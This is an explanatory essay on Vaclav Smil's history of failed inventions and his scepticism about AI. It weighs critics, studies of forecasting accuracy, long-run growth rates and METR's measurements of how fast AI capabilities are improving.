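# Vaclav Smil's history of failed inventions as a caution about AI

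## Smil's book and what he says about AI

Vaclav Smil (born 1943) is a Czech-Canadian scholar of energy, food and the environment. His book *Invention and Innovation: A Brief History of Hype and Failure*, which MIT Press published in February 2023, tells the stories of nine inventions that fell short of their promise or did serious harm. Smil uses them to warn against sweeping claims for new technology, including those for artificial intelligence (AI). The book gives AI only about two pages, but Smil had spoken about it earlier and has returned to it since, so readers can piece together his position and check it against events.

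Smil left Czechoslovakia in 1969, earned a doctorate in geography in Pennsylvania, and moved in 1972 to the University of Manitoba, where he is now professor emeritus. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *Invention and Innovation*, credits him with more than forty books. He works from physical quantities such as tonnes, watts and rates of growth, and asks whether a promised change could happen at the required scale by the promised date. He has also applied this approach to predictions of disaster. According to a critical profile in The Walrus, he rebuilt the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 forecast of global collapse, and dismissed it as simplistic. The same profile criticizes his recent work on energy as one-sided because it emphasizes obstacles and offers little that might work.

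### The argument of the book

Publishers Weekly's review of *Invention and Innovation* quotes Smil's aim as "a modest reminder of the world as it is". Much of his argument rests on the distinction between invention and innovation, words that people often use interchangeably. An invention is a new device, material, process or idea. Innovation is the work of introducing, adopting and mastering such things, according to a passage in Novel Investor's notes on the book, which quote it at length. There can therefore be "plenty of invention without commensurate innovation". For example, a program trained to read x-rays is an invention, and innovation comes when hospitals buy it, trust it and rearrange their work around it. The United States granted 911 patents between 1800 and 1810 and 1,653,000 in the 1990s, but these counts measure only invention, not how many of the ideas came into use.

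Smil sorts his failures into three groups, one to a chapter, under titles that Penguin Random House's *Invention and Innovation* lists:

- inventions that turned from welcome to undesirable: leaded gasoline, the insecticide DDT, and chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer
- inventions that were to dominate and do not: airships, nuclear fission and supersonic flight
- inventions "that we keep waiting for": travel in vacuum tubes, cereals that fix their own nitrogen, and controlled nuclear fusion

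In the last chapter, Smil (2023) turns from these cases to the present and draws four lessons. Every major advance brings harms, some of which appear only decades later. A rush to be first to market may lead to a convenient design rather than a good one. Nobody can judge early on whether an invention will eventually be accepted or succeed commercially. Doubt is appropriate when a problem is so hard that even decades of effort and plenty of money don't guarantee success. The third lesson applies to confident dismissal as much as to confident promotion, and Smil does not always follow it when he discusses AI.

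Smil's practical objection to hype is that it takes away people's motive to waste less. In Pictet's *Vaclav Smil on overhyped inventions, category errors and missed opportunities*, an interview about the book, he complains that excited reporting amounts to telling people there is "no need to worry" because some brilliant device will always save them. In the book, he asks only for a better balance between searching for new inventions, which he does not oppose, and spreading things that already work.

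### The passage on AI

Smil brings up AI in the last chapter of *Invention and Innovation*, along with other announced breakthroughs he distrusts, including the colonisation of Mars, brain-computer interfaces and self-driving cars. A reviewer for the site Techsoc was surprised at how little space the book gives to AI.

Smil thinks the name "artificial intelligence" is misleading. In the passage Novel Investor quotes, he writes that engineers have applied "fairly rudimentary analytical techniques" to find patterns that human senses do not easily pick out. Computers can then store, recall and act on those patterns at a scale and speed no person can match. His examples are the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov and a program that learned from hundreds of thousands of x-ray images to detect a cancerous lesion in breast tissue.

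Smil already held this view before the Covid-19 pandemic, when the president of his university asked him about AI in an interview for UM Today, *Conversation with a Visionary*. He described a weeding machine that learns to pick out weeds after someone feeds it a thousand images of them from every angle. He considered this a fairly simple learning program, not intelligence. He added, wrongly, that IBM's Deep Blue had merely remembered every chess move ever made. Deep Blue chose its moves mainly by searching ahead through enormous numbers of possible positions and scoring them. Smil said real AI would arrive when a machine stopped checking whether a molecule fits a protein and decided to read some poetry, and added, "I don't see getting there in anybody's lifetime."

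Smil's poetry test depends on whether a machine has wishes of its own, so a machine could do all of a chemist's work and still fail it. Someone who accepts the test can keep denying that AI exists whatever programs achieve, which makes Smil's "lifetime" forecast very hard to check against any measure of performance.

Smil relies on Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, for the charge that people mistake pattern-finding for thought. Jordan complains that people speak as if computers contained some kind of intelligent thought that drives technical progress and competes with humans. "We don't have that, but people are talking as if we do," he told The Institute (2021), a magazine of the engineering association IEEE. *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says* (Pretz, 2021) reports his fuller view that AI systems match people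 at low-level pattern recognition but only imitate them at the level of reasoning. His remarks concern the systems of 2021 and leave open what later ones might do.

Smil then lists the faults of neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. His list has the same order as C. Q. Choi's article in the October 2021 issue of the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, but leaves out one item, the difficulty of explaining a network's decisions. Smil has written for the magazine and probably worked from the article, though the matching order is the only evidence for this. *7 Revealing Ways AIs Fail*, a teaching handout from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, summarises the findings that Choi collected.

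| Fault | What it means | Choi's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brittleness | The network fails on patterns it has not met before | Image recognisers that knew an upright school bus missed a rotated one 97 percent of the time on average |
| Bias | Skewed data lead to systematically unfair decisions | A US health-care algorithm took high spending as a sign of illness, and so put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients |
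| Catastrophic forgetting | New training wipes out old skills | A detector of faked images learned to spot new kinds of fake and lost the ability to spot the old kinds |
| Poor sense of uncertainty | The network can be confident and wrong | A Tesla on autopilot hit a white truck against a bright sky in 2016, killing the driver |
| Lack of common sense | The network misses what people take for granted | The best model in one test wrote logically coherent sentences slightly less than 32 percent of the time |
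| Weakness at mathematics | Long chains of steps go wrong | A network solved about 5 percent of problems from high-school competitions |

Smil finds the networks' weakness in mathematics most surprising. Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley and his colleagues had trained a network on hundreds of thousands of problems with worked solutions, then tested it on 12,500 competition problems. Smil writes that networks struggle even with problems that high-school competitors routinely master. But the 90 percent human score that Choi reports belongs to a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, not a typical competitor. Smil also leaves out the fixes that Choi describes, such as a revised version of the health-care algorithm with 84 percent less bias and a way to reduce forgetting by mixing a little of the old material into the new training.

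Smil concludes from this list that AI is a complex undertaking whose progress "must be measured across decades and generations", and that it has succeeded on "some relatively easy tasks" while a much larger realm of intelligence is beyond the reach of machines. The list supports this conclusion less well than it seems to, because a list of faults shows how good the systems were at one moment, not how quickly they were improving. To show that, Smil would have needed scores from several years, and he gives none in the quoted passage.

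Elsewhere in the chapter he discusses AI in medicine, where his argument is stronger because the subject is adoption. He writes sarcastically that AI should have taken over all medical diagnosis by now; instead, IBM announced in January 2022 that it was selling Watson, its best-known AI system, and leaving health care. He also cites a 2018 survey by Stanford Medicine researchers, in which 74 percent of responding physicians said that electronic health records had increased their workload and 69 percent said that the records took time away from patients. Electronic records are not AI, but they show how a hospital can install a working technology and get less from it than the sellers promised, which is another example of the gap between invention and innovation. Watson is weaker evidence, since one company's retreat may reflect a poor product or business plan.

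Smil wrote all of this before the public discovered chatbots. He mentions in the book that he wrote it in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, about ten weeks before the book came out.

### What he has said since

His fullest later statement is *Innovation with grains of salt*, an essay for the Swiss bank Pictet. It is undated, but it refers to a book of June 2024 and to "the world of 2024", which places it in the second half of that year. Smil calls the hype about health and energy cautious compared with the claims for AI. He writes that he does not see large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, setting off fundamental changes in society, crime or politics.

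Smil's main target is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist who popularised the idea of the singularity, a point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and technological change becomes so fast and deep that it breaks the continuity of human history. Kurzweil expects it no later than 2045. He also expects that, sometime between 2029 and 2035, the yearly chance of dying will stop rising with age for people who look after their health and use new therapies. Smil ridicules this as eternal life for anyone who can hang on until 2029. Kurzweil's is a weaker claim, because at a constant risk of one in a thousand per year, people would live another thousand years on average and would still die. Smil also admits that most of the talk about AI does not go as far as Kurzweil, so refuting Kurzweil does not refute the more moderate forecasts. According to a review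 essay in American Affairs, Smil himself believes in a singularity of sorts, but places it in the past, in the burst of invention of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

Smil's other target is Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wrote that AI "will save the world" and can improve everything people care about. In response, Smil asks readers to write a short list of what matters most and consider what AI will do for each item in five or ten years. His own list has the elimination of nuclear weapons, the economic development of Africa and the end of malnutrition.

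Smil's list works well as a reply to Andreessen because it turns a vague promise into specific goals with dates. But it is a very severe general test of a technology, because politics and money stand in the way of all three goals, and it is hard to think of any invention that would have achieved one of them within a decade. The list also fits badly with the end of the same essay, where Smil calls small, steady gains in efficiency the most consequential innovations of the past fifty years. If AI contributed to such gains, it would matter a great deal by his own standard, but his list would not measure that contribution.

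Smil has said little publicly about AI since then, and The Walrus reports that he has stopped giving interviews to journalists. His most recent substantial remarks were in a webinar for Fundación Bankinter, a Spanish foundation that studies future trends. The webinar probably took place in early 2026, since Manzano (2026), in *Webinar Vaclav Smil*, forwarded the notice to a mailing list on 21 January. Smil spoke in English, but the foundation's published account is an edited and translated summary, so its phrasing cannot be taken as his.

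Most of the webinar concerned electricity for data centres. Fundación Bankinter's *Vaclav Smil* reports that, when asked how much of AI's expected growth in energy use is inevitable, Smil said part of the demand will be real and a significant fraction is hype. He compared AI with the early days of personal computers and the internet, when promoters promised total transformation and the result was partial. Nobody knows which uses will last, and he warned against projecting the present forward in a straight line. He said scarce energy should go first to health and long-term care, naming diagnosis, hospital management, clinical trials and fewer medical errors, and then to reducing food waste.

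If the summary is accurate, Smil's tone has shifted. In the book he used medicine as an example of AI's broken promises, but in the webinar he presents it as the best reason to build the data centres. He also now compares AI to personal computers and the internet, which did not deliver everything their promoters promised but were far more successful than airships and vacuum trains.

### Three separate claims

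Smil's remarks contain three claims that he tends to run together, and they need different evidence.

One of Smil's claims about AI is that it finds patterns without thinking, and that it is brittle, forgetful, short of common sense and bad at mathematics. He took this claim from computer scientists, and it has little to do with his own expertise or with the history of failed inventions. Tests of current systems can settle most of it, but not the question of what counts as thinking.

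Smil also makes a prediction about how fast the systems will improve. In the book he expects this to take "decades and generations", and in the earlier interview he did not expect it within anyone's lifetime. Testing this means measuring the same abilities over several years. Smil's long-run growth rates for engines, crops and materials could be relevant, but only if AI improves the way those things do.

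His historical cases address the remaining claim, about how much AI will change society, most directly. This claim covers his doubts about crime and politics, his list of world problems, and his expectation that the transformation will be partial. Evidence for or against it has to come from hospitals, firms, power grids and governments, and will arrive later than test scores. A program that solved every competition problem would prove the book wrong about mathematics but might not reduce malnutrition.

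## The nine failed inventions and whether AI resembles them

Smil's three groups of inventions failed in very different ways, so what they imply about AI depends on which group one has in mind.

### Leaded gasoline, DDT and CFCs

In early car engines, part of the fuel exploded on its own before the flame from the spark reached it. This "knocking" wasted fuel and damaged pistons. To prevent it, engineers could compress the fuel less, which made engines less efficient, or add something to the fuel. They already knew that engines did not knock on ethanol. Thomas Midgley and Charles Kettering, who worked on the problem for General Motors (GM), called ethanol the "fuel of the future". According to Novel Investor, Midgley and Kettering estimated that 9 percent of American crop production could supply enough ethanol for a 20 percent blend.

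But ethanol cost more than gasoline and was in short supply, and GM could not control the industry that would make it. Tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking at a concentration of 0.04 percent, for about a penny a gallon. It went on sale in 1923 as "ethyl gas", a name that didn't mention lead. GM claimed to know of no other material that would stop the knocking.

People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. At the plant that processed the lead additive for gasoline, 35 workers developed neurological symptoms and five of them died. On the day of the fifth death, in 1924, the US Bureau of Mines announced that the public was in no danger. Three years later the Surgeon General's office set a voluntary limit of 3 grams per gallon, which became the world standard. Between 1945 and 1975 Americans burned 2 trillion gallons of leaded gasoline, releasing about 4.7 million tons of lead into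 the environment.

The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a phase-out of leaded gasoline in 1973. *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, Rao's review of Smil's book, notes that even then the main motive was smog. New cars needed catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins the converters. Unleaded gasoline had 95 percent of the market by 1991, and the average lead level in American children fell by 80 percent between 1976 and 1994.

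The insecticide DDT stopped a wartime typhus outbreak in Naples and helped cut malaria in Italy by 80 percent in two years. It failed because it persists for decades and builds up in animals, thinning the eggshells of birds of prey, and because farmers sprayed so much of it that insects became resistant.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which Midgley and Kettering introduced in 1930, gave households a nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerant. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and their chlorine destroys ozone. Chemists identified this danger only in 1974.

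Smil's lesson that harms can appear late best fits CFCs, whose effect on ozone he calls truly unforeseeable. It fits lead poorly, because the danger was known and officials played it down. He also finds it encouraging that in all three cases people found substitutes and governments enforced bans across most of the world.

### Fission, airships and supersonic flight

Nuclear fission works too, but it didn't take over the supply of electricity as its promoters expected. In the late 1960s and early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission projected 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but the country had only about a hundred by then. General Electric predicted in 1974 that fossil-fuel power stations would be gone by 1990.

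According to Smil, the biggest cause was that demand for electricity grew more slowly, so utilities canceled plants they no longer needed. American generation had at least doubled in each decade from the 1940s through the 1960s, but it grew by a little under half in the 1970s, by a third in the 1980s and not at all between 2010 and 2019.

Costs also rose far beyond estimates. In 1975, a public utility in Washington State planned to build two plants for $2.5 billion. By 1982 the estimate had reached $12 billion, and the utility then stopped work and defaulted on its bonds. New regulations, public distrust and delays further hurt nuclear power. Fission supplied about 10 percent of the world's electricity in 2021, and Smil calls it a "successful failure", meaning a technology that works and is used but falls far short of its promoters' promises.

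Airships carried passengers across the Atlantic in comfort, and the *Graf Zeppelin* flew 1.7 million kilometers. Smil thinks faster airplanes ended airship travel, not the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937. The *Hindenburg* flew at 122 kilometers per hour, while Boeing's flying boat of the same period flew at 300.

The supersonic Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003 and never made a profit. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so the plane needed a narrow cabin and burned three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. Its sonic boom also made it unwelcome over land.

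No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. The American company Boom flew a small test plane faster than sound in January 2025, but an airliner is a much larger and more expensive project.

Early success does not predict dominance. The physics of fission was sound, but forecasters were wrong about customers and construction costs.

### Hyperloop, nitrogen-fixing cereals and fusion

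Elon Musk presented the hyperloop in August 2013 as a new mode of transportation in which pods would travel at up to about 760 miles per hour through a tube with most of the air pumped out. The English inventor George Medhurst had proposed travel through tubes in 1810. In 1825 a London company sought £20 million for a vacuum tunnel to Edinburgh, a trip that would take five minutes. Several short lines driven by air pressure ran in the nineteenth century, including 550 meters at London's Crystal Palace in 1864 and 95 meters under Broadway in the 1870s. The American rocket engineer Robert Goddard suggested magnetic levitation inside a tube in 1904, and a researcher at the RAND Corporation revived the idea in 1972.

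The main obstacle is the tube. Its walls must withstand a thousandfold pressure difference along hundreds of kilometers, and the metal expands and contracts with the weather. Over the 50°C range Smil assumes between the coldest and hottest days, a kilometer of steel changes length by about 60 centimeters, so a long line needs many expansion joints, each of which must also hold a near vacuum. Tunnels would avoid much of this, but the world's longest railway tunnel, the 57-kilometer Gotthard Base Tunnel in Switzerland, took 17 years to build and cost $10.5 billion.

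Nobody has yet opened a commercial hyperloop line. Hardt Hyperloop, a European developer, raised several million euros in November 2026 for the next phase of technology development, according to IO+'s *Hardt Hyperloop makes a comeback with a multi-million investment* (2026). That is a very small sum compared with the cost of a tunnel.

In September 2026 Musk proposed a 200-mile-per-hour "hyperloop" between Austin and San Antonio, though high-speed trains already reach that speed without a vacuum. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk pitches 200-mph Austin-San Antonio ‘Hyperloop’ tunnel, again* that Musk has made versions of this promise for a decade. Begeek's *Hyperloop au Texas, la nouvelle promesse d'Elon Musk sent le déjà-vu* (2026) points out that the proposal came as an AI-generated video without a timetable or technical details.

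Cereals that fix their own nitrogen would need much less fertilizer, and researchers have tried to produce them since 1917. Peas, beans and other legumes get nitrogen from bacteria in their roots. No major food crop outside the legume family has evolved the same partnership, and scientists have not managed to create it or to transfer the nitrogen-fixing genes.

Controlled fusion would copy the process that powers the Sun, and governments have spent at least $60 billion on it over seven decades. The fuel must stay extremely hot and dense, neutrons damage the vessel that holds it, and the equipment uses a great deal of power. Smil calculates that ITER, the international test reactor in France, would run at a net loss of 100 megawatts if it generated electricity.

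Fusion has advanced since Smil wrote. In December 2022 a laboratory in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, though far less than the lasers drew from the grid. But in 2024 ITER's managers delayed the start of its research to 2034, and no fusion plant sells electricity.

Smil concludes that money and persistence do not guarantee success. That is true of all three inventions, but it does not mean they will never work. Cost may be a bigger obstacle to a hyperloop than physics, and fusion researchers have made measurable progress.

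### Which group AI could belong to

People already use AI, so AI as a whole does not belong with the inventions they are still waiting for. Particular promises about AI, such as Kurzweil's singularity, could belong there.

Fission is the best parallel for anyone who thinks AI is useful but oversold. Even if the technology kept working, AI would follow fission if customers wanted much less of it than builders had planned for, or if projects cost several times their estimates. The airship is a less convincing parallel, because whatever replaces today's AI systems will probably be another kind of AI.

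GM was right that adding lead to gasoline would stop engines from knocking. Lead did so much damage because it was effective and cheap and went into almost every car. Someone who cites leaded gasoline as a warning about AI is therefore assuming that AI will succeed commercially, the opposite of what someone who cites the hyperloop assumes. Investors should avoid funding projects like the hyperloop, while governments should test products like leaded gasoline before they spread. Both warnings can apply to AI, but to different products and claims.

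If AI turns out to be harmful, it will resemble lead more than CFCs in that the warnings came early. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall the statement on the risk of human extinction that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most cited researchers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the loudest alarms came from the developers themselves. GM, by contrast, had denied that there was any health concern about lead.

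### The case against Smil's reading

Jon Askonas, a political scientist at the Catholic University of America, started the book sympathetic to Smil and finished it "vehemently rejecting" his position. In *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a review essay published in American Affairs in winter 2023, he argues that we should judge an invention by asking what would have happened without it.

If governments had banned leaded gasoline between 1921 and 1950, he writes, cars would have cost more and polluted more, and aviation might have been set back by decades, because aircraft engines needed high-octane fuel that was at first impossible to make without lead. He also doubts that gasoline was the main source of the lead in people's blood. Researchers in northern Italy added lead with a distinctive isotope to an entire region's gasoline and tested blood samples for it. They found that gasoline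 supplied 25 percent of the lead in the blood of people in the most industrial urban areas and 8 percent in the countryside.

The argument is good for aircraft but weaker for cars. Askonas compares using leaded gasoline with banning it and having little to replace it, but GM had ethanol as an alternative, although an expensive one. Leaded gasoline also accounted for a quarter of the lead in city dwellers' blood, which is a lot for one avoidable source.

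Askonas also argues that politics and the media stopped some of the inventions that Smil thinks economics stopped. Newsreels showed the burning *Hindenburg* to cinema audiences across the country, and the airship was full of flammable hydrogen only because the United States refused to export helium. But he admits that airplanes would have beaten airships anyway.

He is more persuasive about fission. The United States replaced an agency whose job was to build nuclear power with one whose job was to make it safe. Smil's own figures give him some support, because France used the same physics and got 80 percent of its electricity from fission. But the change of regulator doesn't explain why American demand for electricity stopped doubling every decade.

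Askonas's best evidence comes from the cover of Smil's book, which reproduces an 1829 cartoon by William Heath mocking the inventors of the day. The cartoon includes a "Grand Vacuum Tube Direct to Bengal". Askonas writes that almost everything else in the picture came about within a century, including railroads, automobiles, airplanes and airships. He asks how an investor in 1829 could have known that the tube would be the exception, and Smil gives no good answer in the book. But Heath chose inventions that were fashionable enough to mock, so his cartoon is no fairer a sample than Smil's. Askonas also counts the airship as a success, while Smil counts it as a failure.

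Askonas then defends hype itself with the economist Albert Hirschman's 1967 idea of the "hiding hand". Hirschman argued that people underestimate how creative they will be when they run into trouble, so an honest estimate of the difficulties would put them off almost every ambitious project. They start only because they underestimate the difficulties as well. Askonas adds that society can gain even when the optimists lose. For example, investors overbuilt the railroads and many lost their money, but the tracks remained.

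This idea helps explain why founders exaggerate, and why a country might want some of them to. It doesn't help a hospital or a pension fund decide which founders to believe, and Askonas himself says it works better for a whole technology than for a particular firm.

He also writes that airplanes and AI were both "forever a decade away—until they weren't." That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks missed predictions prove a technology will never arrive, but fusion has also missed its predicted dates and has still not arrived.

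His last objection starts from Smil's own belief that progress is slow. If most technologies improve by only a percent or two a year, useful inventions are precious, and blocking one out of excessive caution does more harm than Smil acknowledges. Knowledge Problem's *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation* supports the essay and adds that Smil wrongly treats all optimism as hype. It also concedes that nobody can predict which promises will prove to be hype, which is close to what Smil says.

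### How often technology forecasts come true

Smil's best answer to these critics is that he claims very little. According to Rao, he admits that he could have chosen other examples. Medhora, in *Necessity's Child*, quotes his aim of reminding readers that "success is only one of the outcomes of our ceaseless quest for invention", and a list of successes does not refute that. But Smil ends the same passage by saying that what was true of the past is "likely to be repeated in the future", which is a claim about how often inventions fail.

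Nine cases cannot support that claim, because Smil chose them for having failed. The same nine failures could come from a set of ten inventions or ten thousand. Critics who list successes make the same mistake. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, observes that writers on long-range forecasting tend to list prescient forecasts if they think such forecasting is feasible and embarrassing ones if they don't.

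It therefore paid for a systematic count. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) and her team extracted every usable forecast of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They found 769 forecasts and could establish the outcome of 435. They counted a forecast as right if the event came within 30 percent of the predicted interval, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 could happen any time from 1997 to 2003. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37 percent) were right. Mullins estimated that random guessing would have got 21 percent right.

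Forecasters who extended measured trends were right 48 percent of the time, while panels of experts were right 16 percent of the time. Mullins concludes that every forecasting method beats guessing, but 16 percent is below her figure for a guess, so her data do not support that conclusion for experts.

She also found that, among events that had happened, forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This seems to contradict Smil's picture of constant overpromising, but the comparison left out anything like the hyperloop, which had not happened. An event that came much sooner than predicted also counted as a miss, so 37 percent is not a success rate for inventions.

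Her scoring rules show why the distinction between invention and innovation matters. In her example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

Open Philanthropy chose the documents partly for their rigor, so they may not represent forecasts in general, let alone press releases. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says the results were difficult to learn from.

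Two other counts suggest that the accuracy of forecasts depends heavily on the field. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely. But *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 80 percent of those in computing and communications were right.

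Transportation forecasts are at the other extreme. Japan has surveyed experts about future technology since the 1970s. HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* reports that about 25 percent of 647 transport forecasts from those surveys had come true, and that forecasts about aviation and rail were the least accurate.

Three of Smil's nine cases are ways of traveling, and none comes from computing. His sample therefore leans toward transport, where forecasts do badly, and leaves out computing, where they have been most accurate. That weakens the analogy with AI only somewhat, because it is easier to predict that computers will get cheaper or spread to homes than to predict how they will affect medicine or crime. The transport researchers also found that experts were least accurate about technologies just entering practical use, as many AI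 products are now.

### Rival readings of history

Fisher and Severini, both of Georgetown University, think much of the dispute about AI is really about history. They use "transformationalists" for people who expect AI to remake society and "skeptics" for people who doubt it will. The two camps disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent and how anyone would know, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether technology will keep growing exponentially. Fisher and Severini think technical knowledge alone cannot settle any of these questions.

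Kurzweil accepts that progress in each technology follows an S-curve, speeding up and then leveling off, but says a new technology always takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, thinks overall progress is itself a single S-curve and that we are somewhere in the middle of it.

Both readings have produced bad forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal mining to predict that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72 percent of the population. In the United States, internet use is now around 92 percent.

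Smil's lesson is that nobody can judge an invention early on. This applies to all early forecasts about inventions, including his own prediction that progress in AI will take generations.

Fisher and Severini put the heavier burden of proof on the transformationalists, who have to defend an answer to all three questions. This is fair to those who call the outcome inevitable, but less so to those who say only that large changes are likely, because people can disagree about what intelligence is and still agree on whether a program has done a job.

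Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in AI's inevitability can help make it come true, because companies and governments that hold this belief will race to build AI first. Smil mostly treats hype as a prediction that turns out wrong, so he overlooks this effect. The effect has limits, since two centuries of enthusiasm for vacuum railways have not produced one.

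## Growth rates and physical limits

Even successful inventions can change the world slowly. Smil argues that most technologies improve in small steps, and that rapid progress in electronics has misled people about how fast everything else can change.

### One or two percent a year

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage, which can be small. In a passage that Novel Investor quotes, Smil puts most yearly gains in food, materials and energy production at 1 to 2 percent. Over fifty years, a quantity multiplies by 1.64 if it grows at 1 percent a year and by 2.69 at 2 percent. At 35 percent, the rate that American Affairs gives for computing, it multiplies by about 3.3 million. The doubling time is 70 years at 1 percent, 35 years at 2 percent and a little over two years at 35 percent.

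| What Smil measures | Period | Yearly change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of large steam turbines | Past 100 years | About 1.5 percent | Up about 4.4 times |
| Energy needed to make steel | Past 70 years | A fall of just under 2 percent | Down to about a quarter |
| Energy stored per kilogram of battery | 1900 to 2022 | About 2 percent | From 25 to about 300 watt-hours |
| Average speed of jet airliners | Since 1958 | None | None |

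Smil writes that American and Russian farmers harvested less than a ton of wheat per hectare at the end of the nineteenth century. American farmers now harvest around 3.4 tons, an average increase of roughly 1 percent a year.

These rates depend on what one measures. Smil measures batteries by energy per kilogram, which matters in a car or a phone. For a battery beside a power station, price matters far more than weight. The price of lithium-ion packs fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023, or 16 percent a year.

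In his American Affairs essay, Jon Askonas explains why electronics could advance so much faster. Computers manipulate representations of numbers, and engineers can keep making those representations smaller. They can't shrink a ton of steel or a passenger, and an airplane that flies faster meets more drag. Smil adds that "the world of 2024 is just a version of the world of 1974," and that people still make electricity, steel, cement and fertilizer much as they did fifty years ago.

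Two figures in this argument are wrong. Smil compares the Apollo 11 computer, which had 62 bytes of working memory per kilogram, with his 2022 laptop, which has 3.5 gigabytes per kilogram. The stated gain is 1.75 billion times, but 3.5 billion divided by 62 is about 56 million. Either Smil or the note-taker made the error. Smil remarks in the same passage that most readers would not have noticed if he had written million or trillion instead of billion. The corrected gain is 40 percent a year, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

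The other error is in American Affairs, where Askonas says that microprocessors improved ten billion times over fifty years of 35 percent annual growth. Growth at that rate gives a gain of about 3.3 million times, and a gain of ten billion times would take about 58 percent a year. Neither mistake hurts Smil's case, since 3.3 million times is still far larger than 2.7 times.

### Why slower processors did not stop AI

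AI belongs to computing, which Smil calls the most important exception to his rule, but he also reports that growth in computing has slowed. Processor performance rose by 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003, by 23 percent from 2003 to 2011, and by less than 4 percent from 2015 to 2018. Performance doubles in about twenty months at 52 percent annual growth, but takes almost eighteen years to double at 4 percent.

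These figures are for a general-purpose processor running ordinary programs, where one step often has to wait for the one before. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and thousands of small circuits can share that work. AI developers therefore moved to graphics chips, which contain such circuits, and then linked tens of thousands of the chips together. They didn't need each circuit to get much faster as long as they could afford more circuits.

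They also found ways to get the same result from fewer calculations, which researchers call algorithmic progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated this gain at about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

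Electronics, which Smil treats as an exception, ran into the same rising difficulty as other fields. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites an economic study which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going by spending far more money and hiring far more people, and customers were willing to pay for the extra research. AI companies may likewise keep up their pace for as long as investors pay, so when rapid progress ends depends partly on funding.

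### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them a large set of mostly software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the more recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. A tenfold gain would take about 116 years at Smil's 2 percent a year.

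A time horizon is not a physical quantity like the efficiency of a turbine, though, and a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the earlier growth look more impressive than it was, but it doesn't account for the recent growth, which took place at horizons well above 30 minutes.

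The human times are also uncertain, because METR often has only a few successful attempts at a task and sometimes has none. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, which remains untested.

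A bigger doubt is whether the trend describes ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. He used the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual one. The projected length was 33 times longer than OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than Google observed. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied. Naam criticizes the extrapolations more than METR's measurements, but his comparison is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as a description of an AI employee.

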